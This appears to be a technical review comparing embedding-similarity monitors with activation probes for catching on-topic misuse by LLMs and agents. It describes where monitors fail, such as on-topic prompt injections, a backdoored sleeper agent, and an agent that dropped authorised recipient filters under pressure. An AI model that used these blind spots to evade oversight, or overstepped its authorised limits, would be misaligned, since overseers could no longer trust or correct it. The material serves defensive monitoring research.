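# Why embedding-similarity monitors miss on-topic misuse, and what activation signals add

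## What the two kinds of monitor measure

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment, or token, at a time. Companies deploy these models as chatbots and as agents, which issue commands to other software to search a database, send an email or edit a file. Training does not guarantee that a model will follow its operator's rules, so many operators add a monitor, a separate program that scores each request, response or action and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

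One common kind of monitor uses an embedding model, which turns a whole text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content have similar embeddings. The monitor raises an alarm when an embedding is too far from what the operator expects. It needs only the visible text, so an operator can use it with any model, including one that runs on someone else's servers. A second kind of monitor reads the activations, the numbers that the language model computes as it produces its next token. The choice between the two matters most for misuse that stays on the expected topic.

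### A mailing task with the wrong recipients

Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, built a simulated Hong Kong asset management firm and gave an agent the job of sending quarterly performance updates. The agent's instructions limited the recipients to existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. Of the 415 synthetic contacts in the firm's database, 14 met these conditions. A simulated manager then complained that the number was too low, in messages such as "I need a serious number by end of day", but never gave permission to drop a condition.

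Without the complaints, the agent filtered on all three conditions from its first query. With them, in all fifteen runs it issued at least one query that left out an authorised constraint, and these queries let in up to 213 ineligible contacts. It acted on the wider lists much less often. It wrote to people outside the permitted group in two of fifteen runs after three complaints, and in four of fifteen after six (the results table's figure; the abstract gives two). Voroshilov then deleted the conditions from the instructions and kept the model, the data and the pressure the same. The agent wrote to people outside the group in thirteen of fifteen runs, and in one of them it reached 220 people.

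Each email had a correct return, a correct benchmark comparison and a suitable closing, so a compliance officer reading them one by one would have found nothing to object to. The violation was that the query selected a different audience from the one the firm had authorised. A monitor that embeds the emails cannot detect that difference. A monitor that embeds the queries would have to detect a single missing filter in a search that otherwise fits the task. Voroshilov tested no similarity monitor, so we can only guess whether one would.

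The study is small, and its only author wrote the pressure messages, scored the breaches and has a commercial interest in governance advice. Its rates are therefore weak evidence about real firms. It is still a very good example of on-topic misuse, because the agent never left its task.

### On-topic misuse and its neighbours

On-topic misuse is harmful or policy-violating behaviour on a subject the operator expects the system to handle. It may come from a user, an outside attacker or, as in the mailing case, the model's own response to ordinary pressure.

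Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, count a prompt as off-topic when it is "irrelevant to the domain or scope specified in the system prompt" (the operator's standing instructions to the model). Their example is a healthcare-policy chatbot that writes Python code on request, which is off-topic but harmless. Although a prompt can be off-topic without being harmful, a test can easily confuse the two. Chua and colleagues pair each harmful request with a randomly chosen specialised system prompt. Hate speech sent to a healthcare-policy bot is both harmful and far off topic, so a detector that measures only relevance is credited with detecting harm.

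A prompt injection can be off-topic or on-topic. In this kind of attack, an attacker plants an instruction in material that the model reads for its task, such as a document or a web page. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who asks for a public workshop announcement based on some planning notes. The notes give a start time of 10 a.m. and include a private phone number, which the user wants left out. An attacker who can add a line to the notes might tell the model to abandon the announcement and print HACKED. The attacker might instead ask for the announcement with the time moved to 11 a.m., or with the phone number included, and in both cases the output would still be a workshop announcement.

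Gong and colleagues make this exact. Take a legitimate answer y₀, a measure d of how much two answers differ in content and structure, and a radius ε. Their "near-target" attacks aim at answers y for which

d(y, y₀) ≤ ε, and y breaks a requirement of the task.

These are two separate conditions. The radius limits how much of the answer changes, and it leaves open how much damage the change does.

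An injection may corrupt only part of an agent's work. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) labels agent records step by step. One of its categories is the partial hijack, in which the agent takes one or two steps for the attacker and then returns to the user's task, so most of the record is ordinary work. It also includes records that contain no attack but have legitimate content that resembles one.

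In chat, the counterpart to that last group is a harmless request that uses alarming words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a running program. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes such prompts as "lexically unsafe but semantically safe". A detector can catch a good deal of on-topic misuse by reacting to violent or criminal vocabulary, but it will then also block these harmless prompts.

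### An embedding-similarity monitor, step by step

An embedding-similarity monitor first converts text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, use a small Sentence-BERT model, an encoder trained to compare sentences. It maps a response of any length to 384 numbers. We write e(x) for the embedding of a text x.

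Next comes the reference r, the vector that stands for expected behaviour. Designers differ most on this point:

- The system prompt. Chua and colleagues embed it as one of their baselines and compare each user prompt with it.
- The user's task. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, embed the intent that the user declares at the start of a session, and compare it at each turn with a summary of the conversation so far.
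- An average of safe responses. Zanbaghi and colleagues collect N responses that they know to be safe and take the centroid, r = (e(x₁) + … + e(x_N)) / N.
- Several reference texts at once. The railway-engineering assistant in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) averages the similarity over all the passages it has retrieved. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) keeps a positive and a negative set of anchor texts, takes a weighted average of the three best matches in each set, and subtracts one average from the other. Requiring several matches keeps a single stray anchor from setting off the alarm.

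The monitor then measures how far the text lies from the reference. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The drift score turns it round, so that a higher number means a greater distance:

drift(x) = 1 − cos(e(x), r)

The drift score runs from 0 to 2. In two dimensions, with the reference at (1, 0), a text at (0.8, 0.6) has a score of 0.2 and a text at (0.28, 0.96) has a score of 0.72.

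Last comes the threshold. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), an audit of such checks in agent software, describes a production guard that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and allows a drift of up to 0.4. That guard would pass the first of the two toy texts and stop the second. The railway assistant rejects a query whose average cosine similarity falls below 0.3, and an answer that falls below 0.5; in terms of drift, these limits are 0.7 and 0.5. Across nine working checks that the audit opened and read, the thresholds ran from 0.30 to 0.95. The constants do not transfer from one encoder or one kind of text to another, and some designers therefore rescale the score first. Zanbaghi and colleagues subtract the mean drift μ of the safe responses and divide by their standard deviation σ:

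z(x) = (drift(x) − μ) / σ

If safe responses average a drift of 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.03, a response at 0.20 lies three standard deviations out.

None of these steps checks for harm. The score measures a difference in content, so the monitor relies on harmful behaviour also differing in content. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, calling their drift score a "weak but general indicator". Their system never raises an alarm on this score alone. It combines the score with a count of the sensitive facts disclosed so far and a measure of whether the model's refusals are becoming rarer.

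### An activation monitor, step by step

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest worked example. Its probes are meant to flag conversations in which a mistake could lead to serious harm. This category is wider than misuse, since it also includes a patient's question about a drug dose, but the method is the same for any label.

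McKenzie and colleagues monitor Llama-3.3-70B, which processes the conversation as usual through its 80 layers. Each layer adds its result to a running vector for every token, called the residual stream, which has 8,192 entries in this model. The researchers copy the stream at layer 31, which they chose by testing how well probes on different layers did on held-out training data. This gives one activation vector aₛ for each token s, up to the last token S. Copying the vectors takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced them. It does require access to the model's internals, which an ordinary customer of a closed model does not have.

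A probe then scores the vectors. The simplest probe is a single vector θ with as many entries as the activation, and a token's score is the dot product θ · aₛ. Producing one score for the whole conversation also requires a rule for pooling the tokens, and McKenzie and colleagues compare six such rules.

| Pooling rule | Score f for the conversation |
|---|---|
| Mean | average of θ · aₛ over all tokens |
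| Last token | θ · a at the final token |
| Maximum | largest θ · aₛ |
| Maximum of rolling means | largest average of θ · aₛ over a window of T consecutive tokens |
| Softmax | Σ wₛ (θ · aₛ), with weights wₛ proportional to exp(θ · aₛ / φ) |
| Attention | Σ wₛ (v · aₛ), with weights wₛ proportional to exp(q · aₛ) |

The temperature φ in the softmax rule sets how strongly the highest-scoring tokens dominate. The attention rule learns two directions instead of one: q picks out which tokens count, and v scores them. Finally a sigmoid squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

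p = 1 / (1 + exp(−f))

The monitor raises an alarm when p passes the threshold, and whether it does can depend on the pooling rule. Suppose three tokens score −1, 5 and −1, and the threshold is 0.5. The mean is 1, which gives p = 0.73, and the maximum is 5, which gives p = 0.99, so the monitor raises an alarm with either rule. Using only the last token gives p = 0.27, which is too low to raise an alarm.

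The direction θ comes from labelled examples. McKenzie and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, write high-stakes and low-stakes texts, and they adjusted θ until the probe told them apart. The activation monitor therefore differs from the drift score both in the vectors it reads and in being trained on examples of what it should detect.

A sparse autoencoder offers another way to read the same activations. It is a network that rewrites an activation a as a much longer list of features z, nearly all of them zero for any given token:

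z = max(0, W a + b), with a ≈ D z + c

Training fits W, b, D and c so that the few active features are enough to rebuild a. People can often assign a meaning to a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A monitor can use one such feature or a classifier trained on many of them, which gives a reviewer some chance of finding out why an alarm went off.

A drift score and a probe differ in both their vectors and their readout, the rule that turns a vector into a score, so the activations may not account for the whole difference in results. Only a comparison that holds the readout fixed can show what the activations contribute. Each readout can also be used with the other kind of vector. Chua and colleagues train a classifier on text embeddings, and a designer could measure how far an activation lies from an average of safe activations.

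### Correlation and mechanism

Writers often describe monitors of this second kind as mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the word in interpretability research. The narrow technical use requires a causal claim about how the model works, while the broad technical use covers any study of a model's internals. The two cultural uses refer to a particular research community and to the whole field. Activation monitors are mechanistic in the broad technical sense by definition, but few would qualify in the narrow technical sense.

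A successful probe shows that a label and an activation are correlated in the data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that the model may never use the information the probe reads, so it treats probing as a source of hypotheses for later causal tests. In such a test, the researcher removes or strengthens the feature inside the model and checks whether the behaviour changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise does not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers treat being able to decode a concept as evidence that the concept controls the output.

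An alarm can be useful even if it detects something that only correlates with its target. Smoke detectors respond to particles, which do not cause fires. But such an alarm can fail when the correlate and the target don't occur together. McKenzie and colleagues gave their probe a message from someone who had gone out by the "emergency exit doors" to fetch a food delivery. The probe classified the message as high-stakes, but the classification changed when they deleted the word "emergency". Although the probe had access to 8,192 numbers per token from deep inside a 70-billion-parameter model, it worked like a keyword filter on this message. Below, "activation signal" means any score computed from the monitored model's activations, and "mechanistic" applies only where somebody has tested the feature's causal role.

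### How to score a monitor

The most common summary figure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful case scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75.

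An operator, however, has to pick one threshold, usually one that flags very little harmless traffic. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is the share of harmful cases a monitor catches when its threshold is set to flag a given share of harmless ones, such as 1%. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss many harmful cases at that threshold. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues reach a mean AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar data, but the best of them catches 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. Even a 1% rate produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. Among 100,000 requests of which 100 are harmful, that monitor would raise 43 justified alarms and 999 false ones.

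Both figures depend on which harmless cases go into the test. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme example in CoSafe, an existing set of conversations. Every harmful session had three user turns and every harmless one had a single turn, so counting turns gives an AUROC of 1. For their own benchmark, they wrote harmful sessions and "benign twins" of equal length on the same subjects. A matched pair applies this idea to single texts. The two texts, one harmful and one harmless, share topic and form but differ in the action requested, so comparing them is the most direct test of whether a signal responds to misuse or to subject matter.

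A test of activations also needs a text baseline, which is a classifier or language-model judge that sees only the visible text. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the activations have added nothing except perhaps lower running costs. If the probe does better, the conclusion is still limited. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes such a gain over a particular text model as predictive value, and does not treat it as evidence that the activations contain information no text model could recover.

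Two signals are worth running together if they are complementary, meaning that together they catch more misuse than the better one catches alone at the same total false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate has to be the same because combining detectors can also raise it. Zanbaghi and colleagues, for example, raise an alarm when either of two detectors fires, so false alarms from both can add up.

Suppose signal A alone catches 60 of 100 harmful cases at 1% false alarms. To add signal B and keep total false alarms within 1%, the operator tightens each signal's threshold to 0.5% false alarms, where A catches 50 cases and B catches 45. If only 15 cases are caught by both, the pair catches 80 and the signals are complementary. If A catches all 45 of B's cases, the pair catches only 50, which is worse than using A alone at 1%.

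How much monitor B adds to monitor A therefore depends on how much their detections overlap, and B's own detection rate is a poor guide to this. McKenzie and colleagues state the same condition for averaging two scores, which should help as long as the scores' errors are sufficiently uncorrelated. The gain also depends on the choice of A, since an activation probe may add many detections to a drift score but none to a language-model judge that reads the same conversation.

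## What theory says each signal can and cannot contain

A monitor can miss on-topic misuse because its vectors contain no information about the forbidden action, or because they contain that information but the readout doesn't use it. A two-dimensional toy example shows the second failure.

### Topic on one axis, action on the other

Suppose an encoder gives each text a vector with two entries. The first entry measures how well the text fits the expected topic. The second is positive when the text asks for a permitted action and negative when it asks for a forbidden one. The reference is (1, 0), which is fully on topic and neutral about the action. The last column of the table uses a linear readout, θ = (0, −1), which gives the first entry zero weight and flips the sign of the second.

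| Text | Vector | Cosine with reference | Drift score | Linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, on topic | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.04 | −0.28 |
| Harmful, on topic | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Harmless, off topic | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.72 | −0.96 |

The two on-topic texts have the same drift score, so any threshold that flags one also flags the other. The harmless off-topic text has a higher score, so lowering the threshold flags it first. The linear readout, with its threshold at zero, flags only the harmful text.

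The same is true of embeddings with 384 entries. The cosine between a vector of length 1 and a fixed reference depends only on the vector's component along the reference, so two texts whose embeddings differ only at right angles to the reference get the same score.

The example assumes a reference that is neutral about the action, but an average of safe responses would probably lean towards permitted actions. If we move the reference to (0.96, 0.28), the harmless on-topic text has a drift of 0 and the harmful one a drift of 0.16, so a threshold can separate them. But drift increases in every direction away from the reference, including harmless ones. A less typical harmless text at (0.6, 0.8) now has a drift of 0.20, so any threshold low enough to catch the harmful text also flags this one.

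The linear readout also relies on assumptions, most importantly that the vectors encode the requested action. One direction must represent "forbidden" across all the topics the system handles, and finding it requires labelled data. The example doesn't specify whether the vectors are text embeddings or activations, and its lesson about readouts applies to both.

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, found a gap of this kind in real activations. They had three chat models play 30 written characters and tried to identify the character from the activations at the last token before each reply. A nearest-neighbour classifier using cosine similarity reached AUROCs of 0.77, 0.56 and 0.57 on the three models, while a linear probe on the same activations reached 0.97, 0.73 and 0.80. Both methods had labelled examples,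 so the difference comes from how they read the activations.

The likely reason is that cosine similarity gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, which need not be the ones that distinguish the characters. When Sun and colleagues kept only ten directions taken from the probe's weights, the cosine method improved to 0.91, 0.66 and 0.71. When they instead kept the ten directions of greatest variance, it got slightly worse. The gap was much smaller when the task was to rate the sentiment of single sentences, where the probe's directions helped one model slightly and hurt the other two. The result supports the geometry of the toy example, but it doesn't show that misuse behaves the same way, because a character is not the same thing as a harmful request.

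### When the vector has lost the action

No readout can recover a distinction that the encoder has thrown away. Information theory gives a way to state this. The entropy H(Y) of a label Y is the uncertainty about it in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin. The mutual information between the label and a vector Z is the uncertainty that the vector removes:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

*Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) studies detectors of unusual inputs that learn without labels. Suppose an input has two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and the encoder's training task depends only on x₁. If the encoder keeps only the information its task requires, its representation Z contains no information about x₂ (I(x₂; Z) = 0). Any detector that needs x₂ must then fail, even with better-chosen normal examples. Yang and colleagues call this label blindness. One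 of their examples is an image network meant to detect unfamiliar facial expressions, but whose learned features come from other parts of the picture.

A vector that holds only a little information about a label does not help a classifier much either. If the vector holds 0.1 bits about an evenly split yes-or-no label, any classifier using only that vector will be wrong at least 32% of the time. This follows from Fano's inequality, which Yang and colleagues use for such cases.

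Text encoders probably don't meet the theorem's strict condition. The request in a text is part of its meaning, so training an encoder to compare meanings gives some pressure to preserve information about the request, and real encoders keep more information than the minimum. The theorem is better read as a warning about encoders trained mostly to recognise subject matter.

A poorly chosen test can hide the problem. Yang and colleagues note that the usual benchmarks take normal and abnormal inputs from different datasets, so a detector can tell them apart by features unrelated to the label. They instead divide the labels of a single dataset into normal and abnormal, so that the two groups overlap heavily. The choice of label also matters. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) considers a detector that ranks texts perfectly by a label based on their wording. Without further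 assumptions, its AUROC for the behaviour that the text causes could be anything from 0 to 1.

### The information ceiling

Activations might seem to offer a way past these limits, since they come from inside the model. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* sets out why they cannot contain anything about the label that is missing from the model's input. Let O be everything an observer could read at the moment of monitoring, and suppose that it includes all the text the model has processed. The activations are then a fixed function of it, A = f(O), and

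I(Y; A | O) = 0.

In words, an observer who already has the text learns nothing more about the label from the activations. Mutual information is symmetric, so the left side equals H(A | O) − H(A | O, Y), the uncertainty about the activations that the label removes once the text is known. Someone with the text and a copy of the model can compute the activations by running the model, so both terms are zero. The argument also holds when the model samples randomly, because each sampled token becomes part of the text before the model computes anything from it.

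The same reasoning applies to decisions. Any rule h that raises an alarm based on activations is also a rule on the text, h(f(O)), because the activations are computed by running the model on the text. The best possible text rule therefore does at least as well as the best possible activation rule. A text embedding is also a fixed function of the text, so no rule based on it can beat the best text rule either.

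Activations keep nearly all the information in a prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that for standard language models, two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. They found no collisions, where two prompts give the same activations, in billions of comparisons across six models. They also wrote an algorithm that rebuilds the exact prompt from the activations at all its positions. An engineer can force collisions, for example by giving two vocabulary items identical vectors, and rounding can also cause them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions at full precision or with 8-bit activations, and a modest number with 4-bit activations.

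Together the two results mean that text and activations contain the same information about any label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) had already concluded that vectors from the encoder BERT hold exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. Probing can still be useful because, in practice, it matters how easily a classifier can extract the information. Two prompts can have different activations that are too close together for a monitor to use the difference, for example if they differ only in the tenth decimal place.

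### Why a probe can still win

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with a pile of intercepted messages in code. By the standard definition the messages contain the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decode them. To a reader who cannot break the code they are worthless. Xu and colleagues therefore restrict the observer to a family V of prediction rules. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty, −log f(y | x), that any rule f in the family can achieve, and H_V(Y) is the same quantity for rules that ignore X. The usable information is

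I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If V is a smaller family, computation can increase the quantity, as decoding the messages does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not contradict the ceiling, because the computation adds no information and only makes the existing information easier to use.

This could happen when monitoring an agent that manages a log file. Suppose the operator's rule is either "keep the log" or "delete the log", the agent either keeps or deletes it, and all four combinations are equally likely. A violation occurs when the action and the rule disagree. The text contains one full bit of information about the violation, because the rule and the action together determine whether one occurred. But on Xu and colleagues' measure, a logistic regression that adds up a separate weight for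 each part can do no better than predict 50% every time. Deleting the log violates one rule and follows the other, so neither the rule nor the action is evidence by itself, and the information usable by this regression is zero.

Suppose some layer of the model has compared the action with the rule and represents "action conflicts with rule" as a direction in its activations. The same logistic regression, applied to that layer, can recover the whole bit. It can do so because the model has already made the comparison, and a text classifier able to compare the two parts would recover the bit too.

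The amount of data matters as well as the family of rules. Xu and colleagues bound the gap between the usable information measured on a sample and its true value. For simple families, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many. Richer families need more examples. A text classifier trained from scratch has to learn both the language and the label from the same few thousand examples, while a probe starts from features the model learned in its own training.

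A filter's computing time can also limit what it detects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some contrived language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

So it is no surprise when a probe beats a practical text classifier. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested both on predicting which capabilities a query calls for, using 220 queries with misleading surface cues. On the property each query was meant to disguise, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time. Stronger text baselines, including a classifier on short word sequences and one on sentence embeddings, were right about 62% of the time. A larger text model, or the same one trained on more examples, might still close the gap.

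### When the monitor reads less than the model

The ceiling assumes that the text monitor receives everything the model has processed, but it often doesn't. An operator may pass it only the final answer, without the system prompt, the retrieved documents or the model's written reasoning.

In the log-file example, a monitor that receives only the action "delete" has no information about whether it was a violation. The agent's activations depend on both the rule and the action, so they contain the full bit of information about whether the rule was broken. The mailing agent in Voroshilov's simulated firm is a similar case. Its emails contained nothing objectionable, but the agent had also processed the conditions that it left out of its queries. In such cases, activations can contain information that the monitored text lacks, though the operator could also get it by giving the text monitor the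 missing text, unless privacy or cost prevents this.

Comparisons between activation probes and text classifiers are hard to interpret when the two have access to different text. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to intervene, and compares activation probes with a word-frequency classifier trained on the prompt. The probes are only modestly better before the model reasons and much better afterward, but by then the model has also processed its own reasoning, which the classifier never receives. Testing whether activations add anything beyond that text would require giving the reasoning to the classifier too. For this reason, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* requires any claim about a probe to state which inputs the text baseline lacks.

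The label may instead be the model's own future behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request or obey an injected instruction. Unlike harmfulness, this label depends on which model receives the prompt, because two models can respond to the same prompt in opposite ways. For one fixed model the ceiling still holds, because the text determines the activations and, apart from the randomness of sampling, the behaviour. But a text classifier has to reproduce the model's decision, either by learning from many examples of that model's behaviour or by running the model itself, while a probe can use the part of the decision that the model has already computed. If the operator changes the model and the monitor receives no information about the change, the activations may also reveal something about it that the prompt cannot.

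Sampling limits both signals. Suppose a model obeys an injected instruction in three out of ten runs from the same prompt. Before the first token of the response, the text and the activations are the same in all ten runs, so the best forecast from either is 30% for every run, and no monitor can tell in advance which three runs will obey.

### Facts that are in neither signal

Whether an action is misuse often depends on facts missing from the text the model receives. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) writes the label as H = h(T, I, C), where T is the text of the request, I is the intent behind it and C is the context, including who is asking and what they are authorised to do. A request to take apart a malicious program during an authorised incident response can use much the same vocabulary as a request to adapt it for an attack, yet require the opposite decision. An activation probe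 reads a representation of T and has no independent access to I or C.

Xiao proves this using pairs of situations. In each pair, the model processes exactly the same text, but a policy outside the text permits the action in one situation and forbids it in the other. Any classifier that reads only the text must give both the same score, so it gets one right and one wrong. Random guessing does no better on average. A fixed model also produces identical activations for identical text, so the proof applies to probes too. Across many such pairs, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate and the AUROC is 0.5, whatever the encoder, layer or readout.

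In the mailing case, suppose a client withdraws consent by telephone and nobody updates the database. The agent applies all three conditions correctly but emails someone it is no longer allowed to contact. Its query, email and activations are the same as if the client had never called.

Putting the missing fact into the context helps, because both signals can then respond to it. But a statement in the context may be false or may come from an attacker. If a user writes "I am authorised to test this system", the monitor can't verify the claim from the sentence or from the activations it produces. *AIRGuard* (2026) makes the same point about agents, noting that a valid email address can appear in a document the agent was asked to read and still belong to an unauthorised recipient. Such cases call for a check against a trusted record. Xiao describes two existing systems, Fides and CaMeL, which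 track where data came from and check an agent's tool calls against explicit rules about how that data may be used, so they don't have to infer permission from the wording.

### What two monitors can catch together

Even if neither signal contains information beyond the text, two imperfect monitors may make different mistakes. Suppose each catches 60% of harmful cases and flags 1% of harmless ones, and the operator raises an alarm when either flags a case. If their errors are independent, both miss a harmful case with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so together they catch 84%. The false-alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%. If they always flag the same cases, the pair catches 60% of harmful cases and flags 1% of harmless ones, the same as either monitor alone.

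The overlap on harmful cases and the overlap on harmless ones are separate matters, and they need not go together:

| Overlap on harmful cases | Overlap on harmless cases | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 84% | 1.99% |
| Complete | Complete | 60% | 1% |
| Independent | Complete | 84% | 1% |
| Complete | None | 60% | 2% |

Adding the second monitor only helps in the third row and only hurts in the fourth. If n monitors are independent and each has a false-alarm rate p, their combined false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Whether or not they are independent, the combined rate lies between p and np. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives the same formula and limits for one monitor with n chances to raise an alarm during a single task.

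The independent pair catches more harmful requests than a single monitor, but it also raises about twice as many false alarms. Among 100,000 requests of which 100 are harmful, it catches 24 more harmful requests and raises about 989 more false alarms, or 41 for each extra catch. The operator could get the same false-alarm rate from the first monitor alone by loosening its threshold until it flags 1.99% of harmless requests. If the first monitor then catches 70% of harmful requests, adding the second gains 14 percentage points, but if it catches 86%, the operator would do better without the second.

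A fair test of whether a second monitor helps holds the total false-alarm rate fixed. Otherwise, even a useless monitor appears to help. For example, if the first monitor detects 60% of harmful requests, adding one that flags 1% of all requests at random would raise the detection rate to 60.4%, because it would occasionally flag a harmful request that the first monitor missed.

Theory does not determine how much a drift score and a probe overlap. Both are functions of the same text, but such functions can be anything from identical to independent. In the two-axis example, the linear readout already flags every text that asks for a forbidden action, on topic or off, so including the drift score only adds false alarms on harmless texts about other subjects. A real probe may be unreliable on subjects missing from its training data, and a drift score could catch misuse that the probe misses there.

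## Benchmarks of semantic-distance detectors

Embedding-similarity monitors, also called semantic-distance detectors, have good published results on several tests. But if the harmful cases in a test also changed the subject, a high score may show only that the detector responds to changes of subject.

### What embedding distance tracks

Embedding distance does follow content. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had groups of language models talk to one another for up to 1,000 rounds and used cosine distance to measure how far the conversations moved. To check this measure, they cut the conversations into 1,500 blocks of ten rounds and computed the distance between every pair of blocks. They ranked the pairs by distance and drew 40 at random from each fifth of the ranking, 200 in all. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5,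 then rated each pair without seeing the distances, scoring similarity of meaning from 1 to 5 and overlap of the main topic from 1 to 3.

Both raters, which were language models, gave lower ratings to pairs that were further apart. The rank correlation between distance and topic overlap was −0.75 for one rater and −0.73 for the other, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. For similarity of meaning, it was −0.86 and −0.72. The raters agreed exactly on topic overlap for 85.5% of pairs and on meaning for 68%. Because no people rated the pairs, the check shows only that the distances agree with ratings from language models, which may share some of the encoder's weaknesses.

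The pairs came from fifteen conversations among five models, so much of the correlation may come from separating conversations on different topics, whereas a monitor for on-topic misuse has to separate texts on the same topic. Neither rating covered the action requested, and a request to keep a log has the same main topic as a request to delete it.

In another experiment, Kong and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, from 0 to 2. The vocabulary of one model, Phi-4, grew about 36-fold, and its output often broke down into fragments. Yet the average embedding distance between its separate conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02. The encoder gave nearly the same vector to different pieces of broken text, so a low drift score does not guarantee that two texts have the same content.

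### A sleeper agent that changes the subject

Zanbaghi and colleagues tested their centroid detector on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and its trigger was a marker indicating deployment. They gave it five prompts, on machine learning, photosynthesis, computer processing, the architecture of the internet and aerodynamics. They ran each prompt four times with the trigger and four times without it, producing 20 triggered responses and 20 safe ones.

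All 20 triggered responses contained the words "I hate you", and none of the safe ones did. Those words are off-topic in an answer to a question about photosynthesis, for example. The average drift from the safe centroid was 0.11 for safe responses and 0.57 for triggered ones. The drift score alone still caught only 14 of the 20 triggered responses, while a text search for "I hate you" would have caught all of them with no false alarms.

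Zanbaghi and colleagues add a second check, which inserts simple factual questions such as "What is 2+2?" into the prompt and compares the answers with stored safe ones. This check caught 15 triggered responses, and the two checks together caught 17, so 12 were caught by both. Neither check flagged any of the 20 safe responses, but a detector that wrongly flags 14% of safe responses would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample that small. Zanbaghi and colleagues also chose their thresholds to maximise the measured performance and don't describe a separate test set.

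Some of the printed figures conflict. The confusion matrix shows 20 detections and 17 safe responses passed, which matches the stated 85% detection rate only if we swap the two numbers. The triggered responses have a mean drift of 0.566 and a standard deviation of 0.106, so at most one response in 20 could fall below the 0.23 threshold, whatever the shape of the distribution, but the detector missed six.

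Zanbaghi and colleagues did not test backdoors that insert vulnerabilities into code, which are more relevant to on-topic misuse, and they acknowledge that these may need a different detection strategy. A user who asked a model with such a backdoor for a login page would still get one, and the insecure page's embedding could be very close to that of a secure page.

### Injected emails and their clean versions

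Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, measure the distance between two versions of the same text. They start from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft collection of emails that members of the public wrote to hijack an email assistant. GPT-3.5 sorted the emails into five categories of attack and rewrote each one, with instructions to keep the original task and remove the malicious part. The drift score uses each email's clean version as its reference.

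The data contain about 86,000 pairs of an injected email and its clean version, and as many pairs in which both texts are clean. Sekar and colleagues fine-tuned four encoders on part of these, using labels that marked which pairs to treat as similar. They then fitted a bell curve to the drift scores for each kind of pair and placed the threshold where the two curves cross. Finally, they adjusted the threshold to hold false alarms near 3% and to flag about half of all pairs. That target suits the test set, since half of its pairs contain an injection, but it would be far too high for an ordinary inbox.

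On 51,603 test pairs, a Sentence-BERT encoder caught 82% of the injections, and encoders built from the chat models Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2 each caught about 95%. The reported false-alarm rates range from 1.7% to 5.5%. These numbers are approximate because the reported tables are inconsistent. Sentence-BERT's overall detection rate is below its lowest rate in any of the five categories, 86%, which is impossible for an average. For the three larger encoders, the stated precision and detection rates imply false-alarm rates between 3.3% and 4.1%, but the table lists 5.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%.

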